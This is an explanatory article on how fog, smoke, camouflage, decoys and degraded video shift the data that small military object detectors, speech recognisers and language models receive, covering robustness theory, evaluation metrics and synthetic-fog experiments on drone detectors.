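# How battlefield conditions degrade small vision, speech and language models

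## What changes between the training data and the battlefield

Armed forces now put machine-learning models directly on drones, vehicles and handheld devices. An object detector draws boxes around the things in a camera image and names them, a speech recogniser turns radio traffic into text, and a small language model translates or summarises that text. All of these models learn from examples and work best on inputs that resemble those examples, but many battlefield inputs do not.

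When the data a model receives in use differ from its training data, researchers call the difference distribution shift. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) write that this shift can significantly limit how well AI works.

### The forms of distribution shift

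Here, x is an input, such as an image, and y is its correct label, such as "tank". The training data have a joint distribution over x and y, and different parts of that distribution can change on the battlefield.

In covariate shift the inputs change while the labelling rule stays put. In symbols, p(x) differs between training and use, but p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the case of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, and a tank in thin fog is still a tank. (If the fog is so thick that the pixels no longer carry any trace of the tank, more training will not help.)

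*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) defines label shift as a change in p(y), how often each class appears, while p(x | y), how each class looks, stays the same. This shift can make a classifier's flags much less reliable even when its error rate for each class hasn't changed. For example, a hypothetical classifier flags 90% of tanks and wrongly flags 5% of trucks. On a test set of 500 tanks and 500 trucks, it raises 475 flags, of which 450 (95%) are correct. On a supply route with 10 tanks and 990 trucks, it raises about 59 flags, of which 9 (15%) are correct.

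Semantic shift means that the inputs in use include a class that was absent from training. A classifier with a fixed list of labels can then only pick a wrong one or report nothing. In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), the US National Academies judge that models cannot robustly flag such inputs as unfamiliar. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new categories and changed appearance as independent kinds of shift, so an input can show both at once, like an unknown vehicle in snow. Class frequencies can also change when a new class appears, a combination that *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) studies as open-set label shift.

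Language is also subject to concept shift, in which the input stays the same but its correct label changes, so p(y | x) changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists it alongside the other forms of shift. In Russian and Ukrainian military slang, for example, "200" means a dead soldier and "300" a wounded one. A model that has learned these only as numbers will transcribe them correctly but miss their meaning.

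### The battlefield conditions

Most battlefield conditions are covariate shifts, at least in the main.

| Condition | What changes in the input | Main form of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke and fog | Particles or droplets scatter light; contrast falls with distance and edges fade | Covariate |
| Snow | White ground replaces the usual background, snow covers the lines of a vehicle, falling flakes hide parts of it | Covariate |
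| Night | Colour disappears and sensor noise grows, or a thermal camera records heat in place of reflected light | Covariate |
| Camouflage | Branches, nets or special covers hide outline, texture and sometimes heat | Covariate |
| Decoys | An imitation has the look of a real target | Semantic or concept |
| New or modified equipment | A vehicle type has no training images, or a known type carries added armour and cages | Semantic, or covariate for modifications |
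| Degraded video | Compression leaves blocks, motion blurs the frame, a weak link drops frames or strips of the image | Covariate |
| Radio jargon | Call signs, code words and clipped phrases come over a narrow, noisy channel | Covariate and concept, with new words |
| Low-resource dialects | Sounds, words and grammar differ from the standard language, and few recordings or texts exist | Covariate, with new words |

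Some shifts come from the equipment itself. According to the National Academies, dirt buildup on a sensor or an update to its software can gradually degrade a model's performance.

Camouflage can stop a detector from finding a vehicle at all, or it can leave the vehicle in plain view but hide the details that identify its type. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch defence research institute TNO, mainly tested the second effect, because its pictures are close-ups from ground level. Vehicles have strong radar and thermal signatures as well as visual ones, as the trade journal JED pointed out in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2022), and multispectral camouflage reduces several of them at once.

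Decoys don't fit the scheme well. Finabel (2025), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, gives the example of the inflatable Sherman tanks that the Allies set out in south-east England before D-Day. A good decoy looks very much like the real tanks in the training images, so a check for unfamiliar images would not flag it, even though the correct label is different. The obvious remedy is to add sensors and labels. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a dataset that combines infrared, polarisation and multispectral images and lists metal tanks and plastic tanks as separate classes.

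Opponents can keep changing their camouflage and decoys, but they don't control fog. An army that collects enough foggy images makes lasting progress, since next winter's fog will scatter light in the same way. Images of this year's camouflage netting may be less useful, because the opponent may use different netting next year, quite possibly because the first one stopped working. RAND researchers compare this to the Second World War, when each side's radar and the devices to counter it evolved in response to each other. Smoke falls somewhere between fog and camouflage, because an opponent decides when to lay it and what to burn but can't control the optics. Armies also change radio codes and call signs on purpose, often on a schedule.

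These changes make training data go out of date. Steier and colleagues recommend estimating how fast a dataset decays and using that rate to predict when a model will need complete retraining. They studied records of network intrusions and malware, so their method applies more readily to tanks and nets than their numbers do.

### Models that fit on the device

An edge model is small enough to run on the device that carries the sensor, or on the user's own hardware, without a link to a data centre. Running without that link is close to a requirement for a drone under jamming.

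Model size is usually measured by the number of parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. In YOLO26, a recent version of the YOLO family of fast object detectors, the five sizes range from 2.4 million to 55.7 million parameters (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, *Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026). On an ordinary server processor, the smallest takes 39 milliseconds per image and the largest 526. An older detector of the smallest class, with 2.5 million parameters, fits in 5.3 megabytes, according to *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?* (2026). Speech recognisers are larger, with OpenAI's widely used Whisper family ranging from 39 million to about 1.5 billion parameters. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) defines small language models as having hundreds of millions to a few billion parameters. Microsoft's Phi-3, with 3.8 billion, runs on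 a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to *How Small is Enough?* (2025). What counts as small therefore depends on the task, since even the largest YOLO26 detector has only about one seventieth as many parameters as Phi-3.

Developers can train a small model from scratch or shrink a larger one, and they have three common ways of shrinking.

Quantisation means storing a model's numbers, and computing with them, at lower precision. Going from 32 bits per number to 8 cuts the model's size to roughly a quarter. Language models usually come at 16 bits, so 8-bit storage at most halves their size. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026), which covers models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, reports that memory use fell by 40–45% with a loss of less than 0.5% in accuracy. For detectors, *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) reports that 8-bit versions of YOLO26 keep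 nearly all of their score on hardware such as Nvidia's Jetson boards.

Pruning removes the parameters that contribute least to a model's output. It can remove single weights or whole neurons, channels or layers. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) explains that removing whole units suits standard hardware better. Some retraining usually follows to recover lost accuracy.

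Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student has its own, smaller architecture from the start, so distillation does not require finding parts of the teacher to remove.

Developers often combine these methods, sometimes with bad results. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* reports that one type of 4-bit quantisation, used with one type of pruning, ruined the model in all 16 combinations tested, although the ruined models still wrote fluent-looking text. The tests used only English benchmarks. The paper also notes that heavy compression may do more harm on inputs that are rare in the training data, but it did not measure this. Before release, developers see the small loss on ordinary data, but there are reasons to think that small models might be brittle in ways that such data do not reveal.

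### Why military training data is scarce and lopsided

*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) attributes the scarcity of military training data to rare events, restricted assets, controlled equipment and the lack of variety in public sources. Much of the data that armies do hold is too sensitive to share. Data is also hard to gather during active fighting, which UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, attributes to harsh, fast-changing and adversarial conditions.

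Military training sets are much smaller than civilian ones. COCO, the standard public dataset for object detectors, has 328,000 images covering 91 classes. Stein and colleagues had 24 training images for each of their 15 types of military vehicle. They could find pictures of only seven of those types under foliage and netting, and of only four under multispectral camouflage.

Public datasets do not supply the missing battlefield images. COCO has cars, buses and trucks, and VisDrone, a large set of drone images from Chinese cities, has no tanks, as Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. Public data on camouflage is largely about animals. About half of the 10,000 images in COD10K, one of the datasets that *The Making and Breaking of Camouflage* (2023) uses, show camouflaged animals.

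The available training data is also heavily unbalanced. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) lists the nine vehicles in a well-known US dataset for recognising military targets, which dates from 2006. Seven are Soviet designs, and the other two are a civilian pickup and an SUV. Even new data made for the purpose has gaps. Liezenga and colleagues tested detectors on 3,316 frames from STORE, a European defence project. All the aerial views come from France and all the ground-level views from Norway, where the snow was, so the selection contains no drone's view of a vehicle in snow. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former US Navy aviator, has said that having many images from one vantage point and few from others is a cause of brittleness. The technology site Fudzilla cited her in its report on an Air Force test in which an algorithm was right about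 25% of the time. Decoys may be another gap, because an army without them has none to photograph. According to War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, Western armies appear to have dropped decoys from their inventories, while Russia keeps a dedicated camouflage regiment.

Picture quality differs too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) compares military vehicle photographs from public sources, mostly sharp and centred on the vehicle, with 289 low-resolution vehicle images cropped from three videos from Ukraine. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) uses drone footage of combat collected from Telegram, X and YouTube. This footage shows real conditions, but only those that somebody chose to post.

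Another option is to simulate the missing conditions. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) starts with a set of military drone images that lacked many real-world conditions and creates greyscale, thermal, night-vision and obscured versions of them. This avoids the cost of collecting new images, but a thermal-looking version of an ordinary photograph contains no measurement of heat.

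### How the scores work

Recall is the share of real targets that a model finds, and precision is the share of its reported detections that are correct. An operator who lowers the minimum confidence for reporting a detection gets more recall but usually less precision. The National Academies suggest that a mission to fix and strike a target may need high precision, while surveillance may need high recall.

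Average precision summarises this trade-off over all cut-offs for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) averages it over classes. A predicted box counts as correct only if its class is right and it overlaps the human-drawn box enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Some studies require an overlap of at least 0.50, while the stricter and more common version averages the score over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

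mAP can fall even when a detector misses no more targets, because strict thresholds reject boxes that are good enough to locate the target. Liezenga and colleagues found that some detectors drew a box around a tank's hull but left out the barrel, which the annotators had included. A T-72 is about 9.5 metres long with its gun forward and just under 7 without it. Seen from the side, a perfect box around the hull has an overlap of about 0.73 with the full box, so it passes only five of the ten thresholds even though the detector has found the tank.

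The standard measure for speech recognition is word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if a recogniser adds enough words. WER gives every word the same weight. In the invented message "move two tanks to grid four one seven nine now", one wrong digit gives a WER of 10% but sends the tanks to the wrong place. Many dialects also have no settled spelling, so a reasonable transcript can count as wrong.

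Whether a large or a small model degrades more can also depend on whether the drop is measured in points or as a share of the starting score. In an invented example, a large detector falls from 60 mAP in clear air to 45 in smoke, and a small one falls from 40 to 28. The large model loses more points (15, compared with 12), but the small model loses a larger share of its starting score (30%, compared with 25%). The large model is still better in smoke.

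The choice is riskier with WER, because counting errors and counting correct words can give opposite rankings. If a noisy channel raises a large recogniser's WER from 5% to 12% and a small one's from 20% to 32%, errors rise by 140% for the large model and 60% for the small one, which makes the large model look more fragile. But the share of correct words falls from 95% to 88% for the large model, a relative drop of 7%, and from 80% to 68% for the small one, a relative drop of 15%, which makes the small model look more fragile.

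## What theory predicts about shifted data and small models

No theorem can promise that a model will work on arbitrary new data, but theory can limit how badly it does when the new data are close enough to the old. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known limit of this kind. It covers models that answer yes or no, so take a network that decides whether an image contains a tank. The network learned from summer photographs and now has to work in snow. The bound is:

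error in snow ≤ error in summer + ½d + λ

Error in summer is the share of mistakes that the network makes on fresh summer photographs. Its developers can measure this before release.

The divergence, d, measures how far apart summer and snow images are for a given class of models, here all networks that share a design and differ only in their parameter values. Any two of these networks disagree on some fraction of summer images and some fraction of snow images. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of networks.

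The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of summer error and snow error that any single network in the class can achieve. If a tank in snow still looks like a tank, λ can be small. A perfect decoy makes λ large, because no network can give the same picture two different labels.

The proof is short. In snow, the trained network's error rate is at most the best joint network's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher in snow than in summer, and in summer the two disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

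The bound is nearly useless for forecasting error on snow. White ground is so easy to tell from grass that even a tiny network could separate the two sets of images, and if the class contains such a network, half of d is close to 1 and the bound allows any error rate. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that measuring λ usually takes labelled images from the new conditions, which an army lacks. The full theorem also has a term for the error in estimating d from a limited number of images, and this term grows with the complexity of the class. With 3,000 images per season and a VC dimension (a standard measure of that complexity) of only 1,000, the term is about 10, although no error rate can exceed 1.

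The bound doesn't show whether small models are worse off either. If the small design is a cut-down version of the large one, it contains fewer pairs of networks that could react differently to snow, so d can only stay the same or fall. But the best joint network is also chosen from fewer candidates, so λ can only stay the same or rise. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes this as a trade-off that involves the "incapacity" of a class to detect the difference between the two kinds of data.

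In an invented example, a large model has a summer error of 4%, a ½d of 30% and a λ of 8%, which add up to an upper bound of 42% on its error. A small model has 8%, 20% and 18%, for a bound of 46%. If the small model's ½d were 12% instead, its bound would be 38%, below the large model's. Even then, the smaller upper bound would not prove that the small model makes fewer errors.

### Shortcuts

Two networks with the same error on summer images can have learned different rules. One may recognise tanks by the shape of the hull and turret, and the other by their green paint. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call rules like the second shortcuts, meaning that they do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change.

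"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but no better than chance when the positions changed. It had learned position, and nothing in the training data showed that shape was the intended rule. A similar problem occurred in practice with a pneumonia classifier, which did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

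The field's favourite example is a military story that probably never happened. In the usual telling, a network meant to find tanks learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. Geirhos and colleagues list this "tank legend" among the older names for shortcut learning.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that simple linear classifiers can rely on a feature like paint even when shape is easy to learn. One of the causes is statistical. If nine out of ten tanks in the training set are green, training puts weight on green early and can take a very long time to remove it.

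More data of the same sort does not reliably help, because even very large datasets contain many shortcuts, as Geirhos and colleagues note. Larger models may not help either. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested ordinary classifiers of several sizes. Larger ones did no better on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against misleading backgrounds, or on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue samples from different hospitals. On a set of satellite images, the first increase in size helped but further increases did not.

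### Two arguments about spare parameters

The case for large models starts with rare examples. A network that has parameters left over after learning the common patterns can also store uncommon ones, such as a tank under netting. These rare patterns hardly affect the average score on ordinary test images. Suppose 2% of those images show netted vehicles. A large and a small model both get 90% of the other images right, but the large one gets 70% of the netted ones right and the small one 30%. Their overall scores are 89.6% and 88.8%, a gap that most developers would accept. On a front where half the images show netted vehicles, the scores are 80% and 60%.

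In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in pruned image classifiers, which lost little accuracy overall but much more on a minority of images. They then had 85 people describe a sample of images. About 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of the others. About 14% of the images in each group had blur, pixelation or similar faults. Spare capacity may therefore matter more for telling one tank type from another than for coping with bad video, although they also found that pruned networks were more sensitive to artificial corruption.

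How much spare capacity a network has depends on the task. Hooker and colleagues found that pruning did less uneven damage on a dataset with only ten classes, and suspect that the pruned network still had enough weights for it. By that logic, a detector with 2.4 million parameters could have spare capacity if it only needs to recognize 15 types of vehicle.

The opposing argument is that spare parameters also store details specific to the training photographs, such as the look of one training ground or the noise of one camera. Removing those parameters would not reduce accuracy in snow and might even improve it. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) propose that a suitable compression method can turn a sufficiently oversized network into a compact one that is just as accurate and at least as robust. Their experiments supported this for some pruning methods but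 not others. The hypothesis applies only to compressing large networks, so it doesn't cover networks that were designed to be small.

Pruning may also fail to remove shortcuts. Green paint is a simple cue that works on most of the training images, so a method that keeps the most useful parameters will tend to keep that cue. It can more easily lose the features for netted vehicles.

### The accuracy line

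Neither argument predicts how much accuracy a given model will lose on shifted data, but its accuracy on ordinary data often does. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary data. For many kinds of shift, the points lie close to a straight line when both axes use the probit scale.

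The probit scale converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 61%.

For classifiers of small everyday pictures, the line relating accuracy on ordinary images to accuracy in artificial fog accounted for 99% of the variation between models (an R² of 0.990). For satellite images from later years, the R² was 0.984. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of ordinary training data moved it along the line but not off it. On this evidence, a small model does worse in fog because it is less accurate to begin with, and its size has no further effect.

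Miller and colleagues also give a simple model in which such a line must appear. Each of two classes is a round, bell-shaped cloud of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and it also displaces them in a random direction, which hardly matters when each point has many dimensions. For any linear classifier that knows nothing about the shift in advance,

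probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(ordinary accuracy)

Loosely, fog lowers α by washing out contrast, and sensor noise at night raises γ.

On an invented line with a slope of 1 and a downward shift of 1, a model with 90% accuracy falls from 1.28 to 0.28 on the probit scale, or to about 61% accuracy. A model with 80% accuracy falls from 0.84 to −0.16, or to about 44%. The weaker model loses 36 points and the stronger one 29, even though both are exactly on the line. The table adds two less accurate models and a second invented line.

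| Line | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1, shift −1 | 90% | 61.1% | 28.9 | 32% |
| Slope 1, shift −1 | 80% | 43.7% | 36.3 | 45% |
| Slope 1, shift −1 | 60% | 22.8% | 37.2 | 62% |
| Slope 1, shift −1 | 40% | 10.5% | 29.5 | 74% |
| Slope 0.7, no shift | 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 | 9.4% |
| Slope 0.7, no shift | 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 | 9.7% |

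The stronger model sometimes loses more points than the weaker one, as it does between 60% and 40% on the first line and between 90% and 80% on the second. Miller and colleagues mention similar trends in object detection, so a small detector could also lose fewer points than a large one.

So a fair test of brittleness has to allow for ordinary accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) had already defined such a measure, effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it. On the first line in the table, a model that scores 80% on ordinary images and 50% on shifted ones has an effective robustness of about +6 points. It is still less accurate on shifted images than the model that falls from 90% to 61%. If small models are brittle because they are small,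 their effective robustness should be negative.

Among the 204 image classifiers that Taori and colleagues tested, changing the architecture made little difference to effective robustness. Only training on more diverse data raised it across several natural shifts, and not every model trained on more data benefited. A method can raise effective robustness and still make a model less accurate on shifted data. Networks trained on deliberately disturbed images gained an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on video frames, but those based on one common design were 8.5 points less accurate on the same frames than the standard version of that design.

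*CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger models within one family of image classifiers lost less accuracy under shift. But the correlation between size and accuracy on shifted data was −0.36 after controlling for accuracy on unshifted data, so extra parameters did not explain the larger models' advantage.

### When the line fails

Miller and colleagues reported some of the exceptions themselves. R² fell to 0.44 when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, but was 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures. Much of the sensor noise in night images is closer to the independent kind. Tissue samples from a new hospital showed no linear trend, and models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on them.

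Their theory also requires that the shift not depend on the models, which is true of fog. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift, for example by adjusting camouflage to defeat a particular detector, the relation can be far from linear.

Sometimes a model's accuracy on shifted data falls as its ordinary accuracy rises. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of networks on the same hospital data for one to ten passes. In nearly all cases, some of the gain in ordinary accuracy came with a loss at the new hospital. They found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed this partly because they compared finished models of different designs and ignored how each model changed during training. A developer who keeps the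 version with the best ordinary score may discard the one that would work best in the field.

Shortcuts explain how the correlation between accuracy on training-like data and accuracy in use can become negative. If tanks stand on grass and trucks on roads in the training data, and the reverse holds in use, any reliance on the background raises the first score and lowers the second. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

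Such reversals may be more common than benchmarks suggest. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many benchmarks show the line because they never change the cues that would do harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that pooling unlike examples can also produce the line, and identified coherent subsets in which it does not hold. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. Similarly, model accuracy could follow the line on average across a set of winter images but not on the whitewashed tanks in that set.

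Wrong labels can also distort effective robustness. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected the labels in a set of difficult images and recalculated effective robustness for 22 models that match images with text. The mean rose from −3.7 points to +2.1. People are also likely to mislabel vehicles in smoke or under nets, so an effective robustness a few points above or below zero is weak evidence on such images.

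Armies may be able to check whether accuracy follows a line by measuring how often pairs of models agree with each other, which takes only unlabelled footage. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rate of agreement follows a line when accuracy does, and only then.

### Predictions to test

To separate these accounts, an experiment needs several models of different sizes that learned from the same data, with both scores for each. A comparison of one small model with one large one can't show where the line is. The accounts then predict different results:

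- If ordinary accuracy is all that matters, small detectors in fog will score what their clear-weather results predict, with an effective robustness near zero.
- If the capacity argument is right, small and pruned models will fall below the line. The gap should be widest for conditions that the training data contain in small numbers. For a vehicle with no training images at all, spare parameters had nothing specific to store, so size should matter less.
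- If shrinking mostly removes features peculiar to the training photographs, compressed models will lie above the line, most clearly where the original network was large and the training set small.
- If shortcuts dominate, a change of paint or background will hurt models of every size that learned from the same pictures, and more varied pictures will help more than extra parameters.
- Against camouflage that an opponent has fitted to one detector, that detector should fall well below the line, even if it had the best score in clear conditions.

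## Experiments with artificial fog, smoke and damaged video

The simplest way to measure how fog affects a detector is to add a set amount of computer-generated fog to clear, labelled test images, run the same model on the clear and foggy versions, and compare the scores. The targets' positions and sizes don't change, so the fog must have caused any drop in the score. Repeating the test with different amounts of fog shows how much it takes to lower the score.

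Researchers had already tested models on images with artificial noise and blur before Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced a standard benchmark in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of damage, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday images. Each kind was applied at five strengths.

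For each kind of damage, the benchmark divides the sum of a model's error rates at the five strengths by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The benchmark score is the average of these ratios as a percentage, so a score below 100 means fewer errors than AlexNet. A second score makes the same comparison using only the errors that the damage adds. The later network ResNet-50 got 23.9% of the clean images wrong, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and scored 76.7 on the damaged ones. But its second score was 105, so damage added slightly more errors to ResNet-50 than to AlexNet. ResNet-50 did better on damaged images mainly because it made fewer errors on clean ones, which roughly fits the accuracy line.

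A model's average score on a corruption benchmark is a poor predictor of how it will perform in any one place. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that an estimate of robustness varies a lot with the choice of corruptions, some of which largely test the same thing. The ImageNet corruption benchmark has three kinds of noise and one of fog, so noise counts three times as much as fog in the average, and an army that expects fog would learn more from the fog score.

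Hendrycks and Dietterich also discourage training on the test corruptions, because doing so makes a model look more robust than it is. They cite earlier work in which training a network on one type of blur did not generalize to other types.

### The fog equation

The fog in that benchmark is a random cloud texture laid over the photograph. Most later studies use an equation from atmospheric optics instead:

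I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

J is the brightness of a point in clear air, and I is its brightness in the foggy picture. The transmission, t, is the share of the point's light that reaches the camera. It falls exponentially with the distance d, at a rate set by the fog's density β. A is the airlight, the brightness of the fog itself, which replaces the light the fog removes.

If half the light gets through 100 metres, a quarter gets through 200 and an eighth gets through 300. The contrast between a tank and the field right behind it shrinks by the same factor, because airlight adds the same brightness to both. On the usual scale of 256 grey levels, a tank that is 40 levels darker than the field in clear air is 20 levels darker at 100 metres and 5 at 300.

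The equation in this form assumes that β is the same everywhere, which is reasonable for a bank of fog but not for battlefield smoke. Smoke comes in plumes, so visibility depends on how much of it lies along each line of sight. A tank 50 metres away behind a plume can vanish while a tree line 500 metres away stays sharp, and a gust of wind can reverse this a few seconds later. *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (Narayanan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) lists uniform density among the unrealistic assumptions that computed haze often relies on.

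Computed fog also misrepresents camera noise. In real fog, the camera adds noise after the light has passed through the fog, so the fog reduces contrast but not noise. Adding fog to a finished photograph reduces both. Computed fog is therefore probably easier to see through than real fog with the same transmission, at least until the contrast is so low that rounding to whole grey levels erases it.

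### A drone detector in ten levels of fog

Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag applied the equation to videos of drones filmed from the ground in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (October 2026). They trained YOLOv5m, a detector with about 21 million parameters, on clear frames only. They then tested it on 91 other videos, first without fog and then at ten fog levels, with β rising from 0.05 to 0.14 in steps of 0.01. They also trained a second copy on an even mix of clear and foggy frames. They trained each version three times from different random starts, and the results varied little.

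The table gives their scores for clear air and five of the ten levels. Precision and recall are for the detector trained on clear frames. The transmission column is calculated from their formula for the centre of a full 1920 × 1080 frame.

| Fog level | Transmission at centre | Precision | Recall | mAP, clear training | mAP, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 97.1% | 91.9% | 56.7 | 51.5 |
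| 1 | 11% | 86.6% | 74.5% | 37.3 | 49.6 |
| 2 | 7% | 80.0% | 58.0% | 27.8 | 48.2 |
| 3 | 5% | 72.7% | 38.2% | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| 5 | 2% | 32.0% | 18.7% | 8.8 | 40.8 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% | 2.2 | 9.3 |

For small drones (under 50 pixels across in the full frame), recall fell from 94.7% in clear air to 82.4% at the first level and 71.5% at the second. Their mAP fell much more steeply, from 52.8 to 25.1 and then 19.5. A detector can still find a drone but report it with so little confidence that false alarms rank above it, which lowers mAP. From about the fifth level on, the detector made almost no confident correct detections of drones of any size.

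Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that fog does not displace the boxes, because the remaining boxes kept an average overlap of about 0.75 with the true ones. There is some doubt about this, because at the first fog level mAP fell by 14% at an overlap of 0.50 but by 34% when averaged over stricter thresholds. Either some boxes fitted less well or the best-fitting ones lost the most confidence.

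They also describe the loss as steepest at the onset of fog. This is partly an effect of how the fog levels are spaced, because β jumps from 0 to 0.05 and then rises in steps of 0.01. The first jump cut the score by 19.4 points, or about 4 per hundredth of β. The next two steps cut it by 9.5 and 9.0 points, so the score fell fastest between β = 0.05 and 0.07. Their practical advice still holds, because testing only in clear air and thick fog would miss how narrow this range is.

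The fog is also heavier than the level numbers suggest. Level 1 already removes 89% of the contrast at the centre of the frame, where most of the drones are. At level 10, a black object there would differ from a white background by about half a grey level, which is too little for any detector to find. The headline loss of 96% of mAP is therefore weak evidence of brittleness, and the results at the first few levels are more informative.

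The same problem affects their comparison of drone sizes. They expected detection to degrade most for small drones, but rejected this hypothesis because mAP fell by 96.0% for small drones, 98.3% for medium ones and 97.5% for large ones between clear air and level 10. But at level 10 the detector finds almost nothing of any size. At level 1, where it is still useful, mAP fell by 52% for small drones, 36% for medium ones and 24% for large ones, as they had expected.

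Because the videos have no depth data, the fog doesn't follow real distance. The formula simply makes it thickest at the centre of the frame and thinner towards the edges. As a check, the researchers ran the clear-trained detector once in fog of even density. The curve had a similar shape, but mAP was 49.2 at the first level and 11.4 at the tenth, compared with 37.3 and 2.2 in the centre-weighted fog. How far the score falls therefore depends on where the fog is drawn.

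When the researchers fed the detector images 1,280 pixels wide instead of 640, recall for small drones fell at every fog level. The detector had trained at 640 pixels, so the larger images were a second shift from its training data, on top of the fog. Two such shifts can compound, and here the higher resolution lowered recall by 3 points in clear air but by 17 at the second fog level. The test doesn't establish whether a detector trained at high resolution would do better.

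### Missed drones, and what training on fog recovers

In a similar study, *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (July 2026), Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues tested three sizes of YOLO11 on pictures of drones, mostly against open sky. They used a neural network to estimate the depth of each point, so the fog thickens with estimated distance. At the farthest points, the fog lets through 67% of the light at the lightest of five levels and about 3% at the heaviest.

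Fog reduced recall much more than precision, so it mainly caused missed drones rather than false alarms. Missed drones are more dangerous for an air-defence crew, because the crew can't tell from an empty screen whether the detector has missed something. The October results show the same pattern up to the third level, where precision was still 73% but recall was only 38%. Beyond that level, precision collapsed too, mostly in fog thicker than any in the July study.

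Both teams found that training on foggy images helped a great deal. The largest gain in the October study was at the fifth level, where mAP rose from 8.8 to 40.8. Pouladi and colleagues replaced 30%, 50%, 70% or all of the training images with foggy copies. Most of the benefit came from including some foggy images, and the exact share mattered less.

The tracking tests give an idea of the size of the effect. The tracking score is 1 minus the error rate, which is the number of errors (misses, false alarms and confused identities) divided by the number of true targets. On one video, the smallest detector scored 1.00 in clear air, 0.27 at the middle fog level and 0 at the heaviest when trained only on clear images. When half its training images were foggy, it scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.57 under the same conditions.

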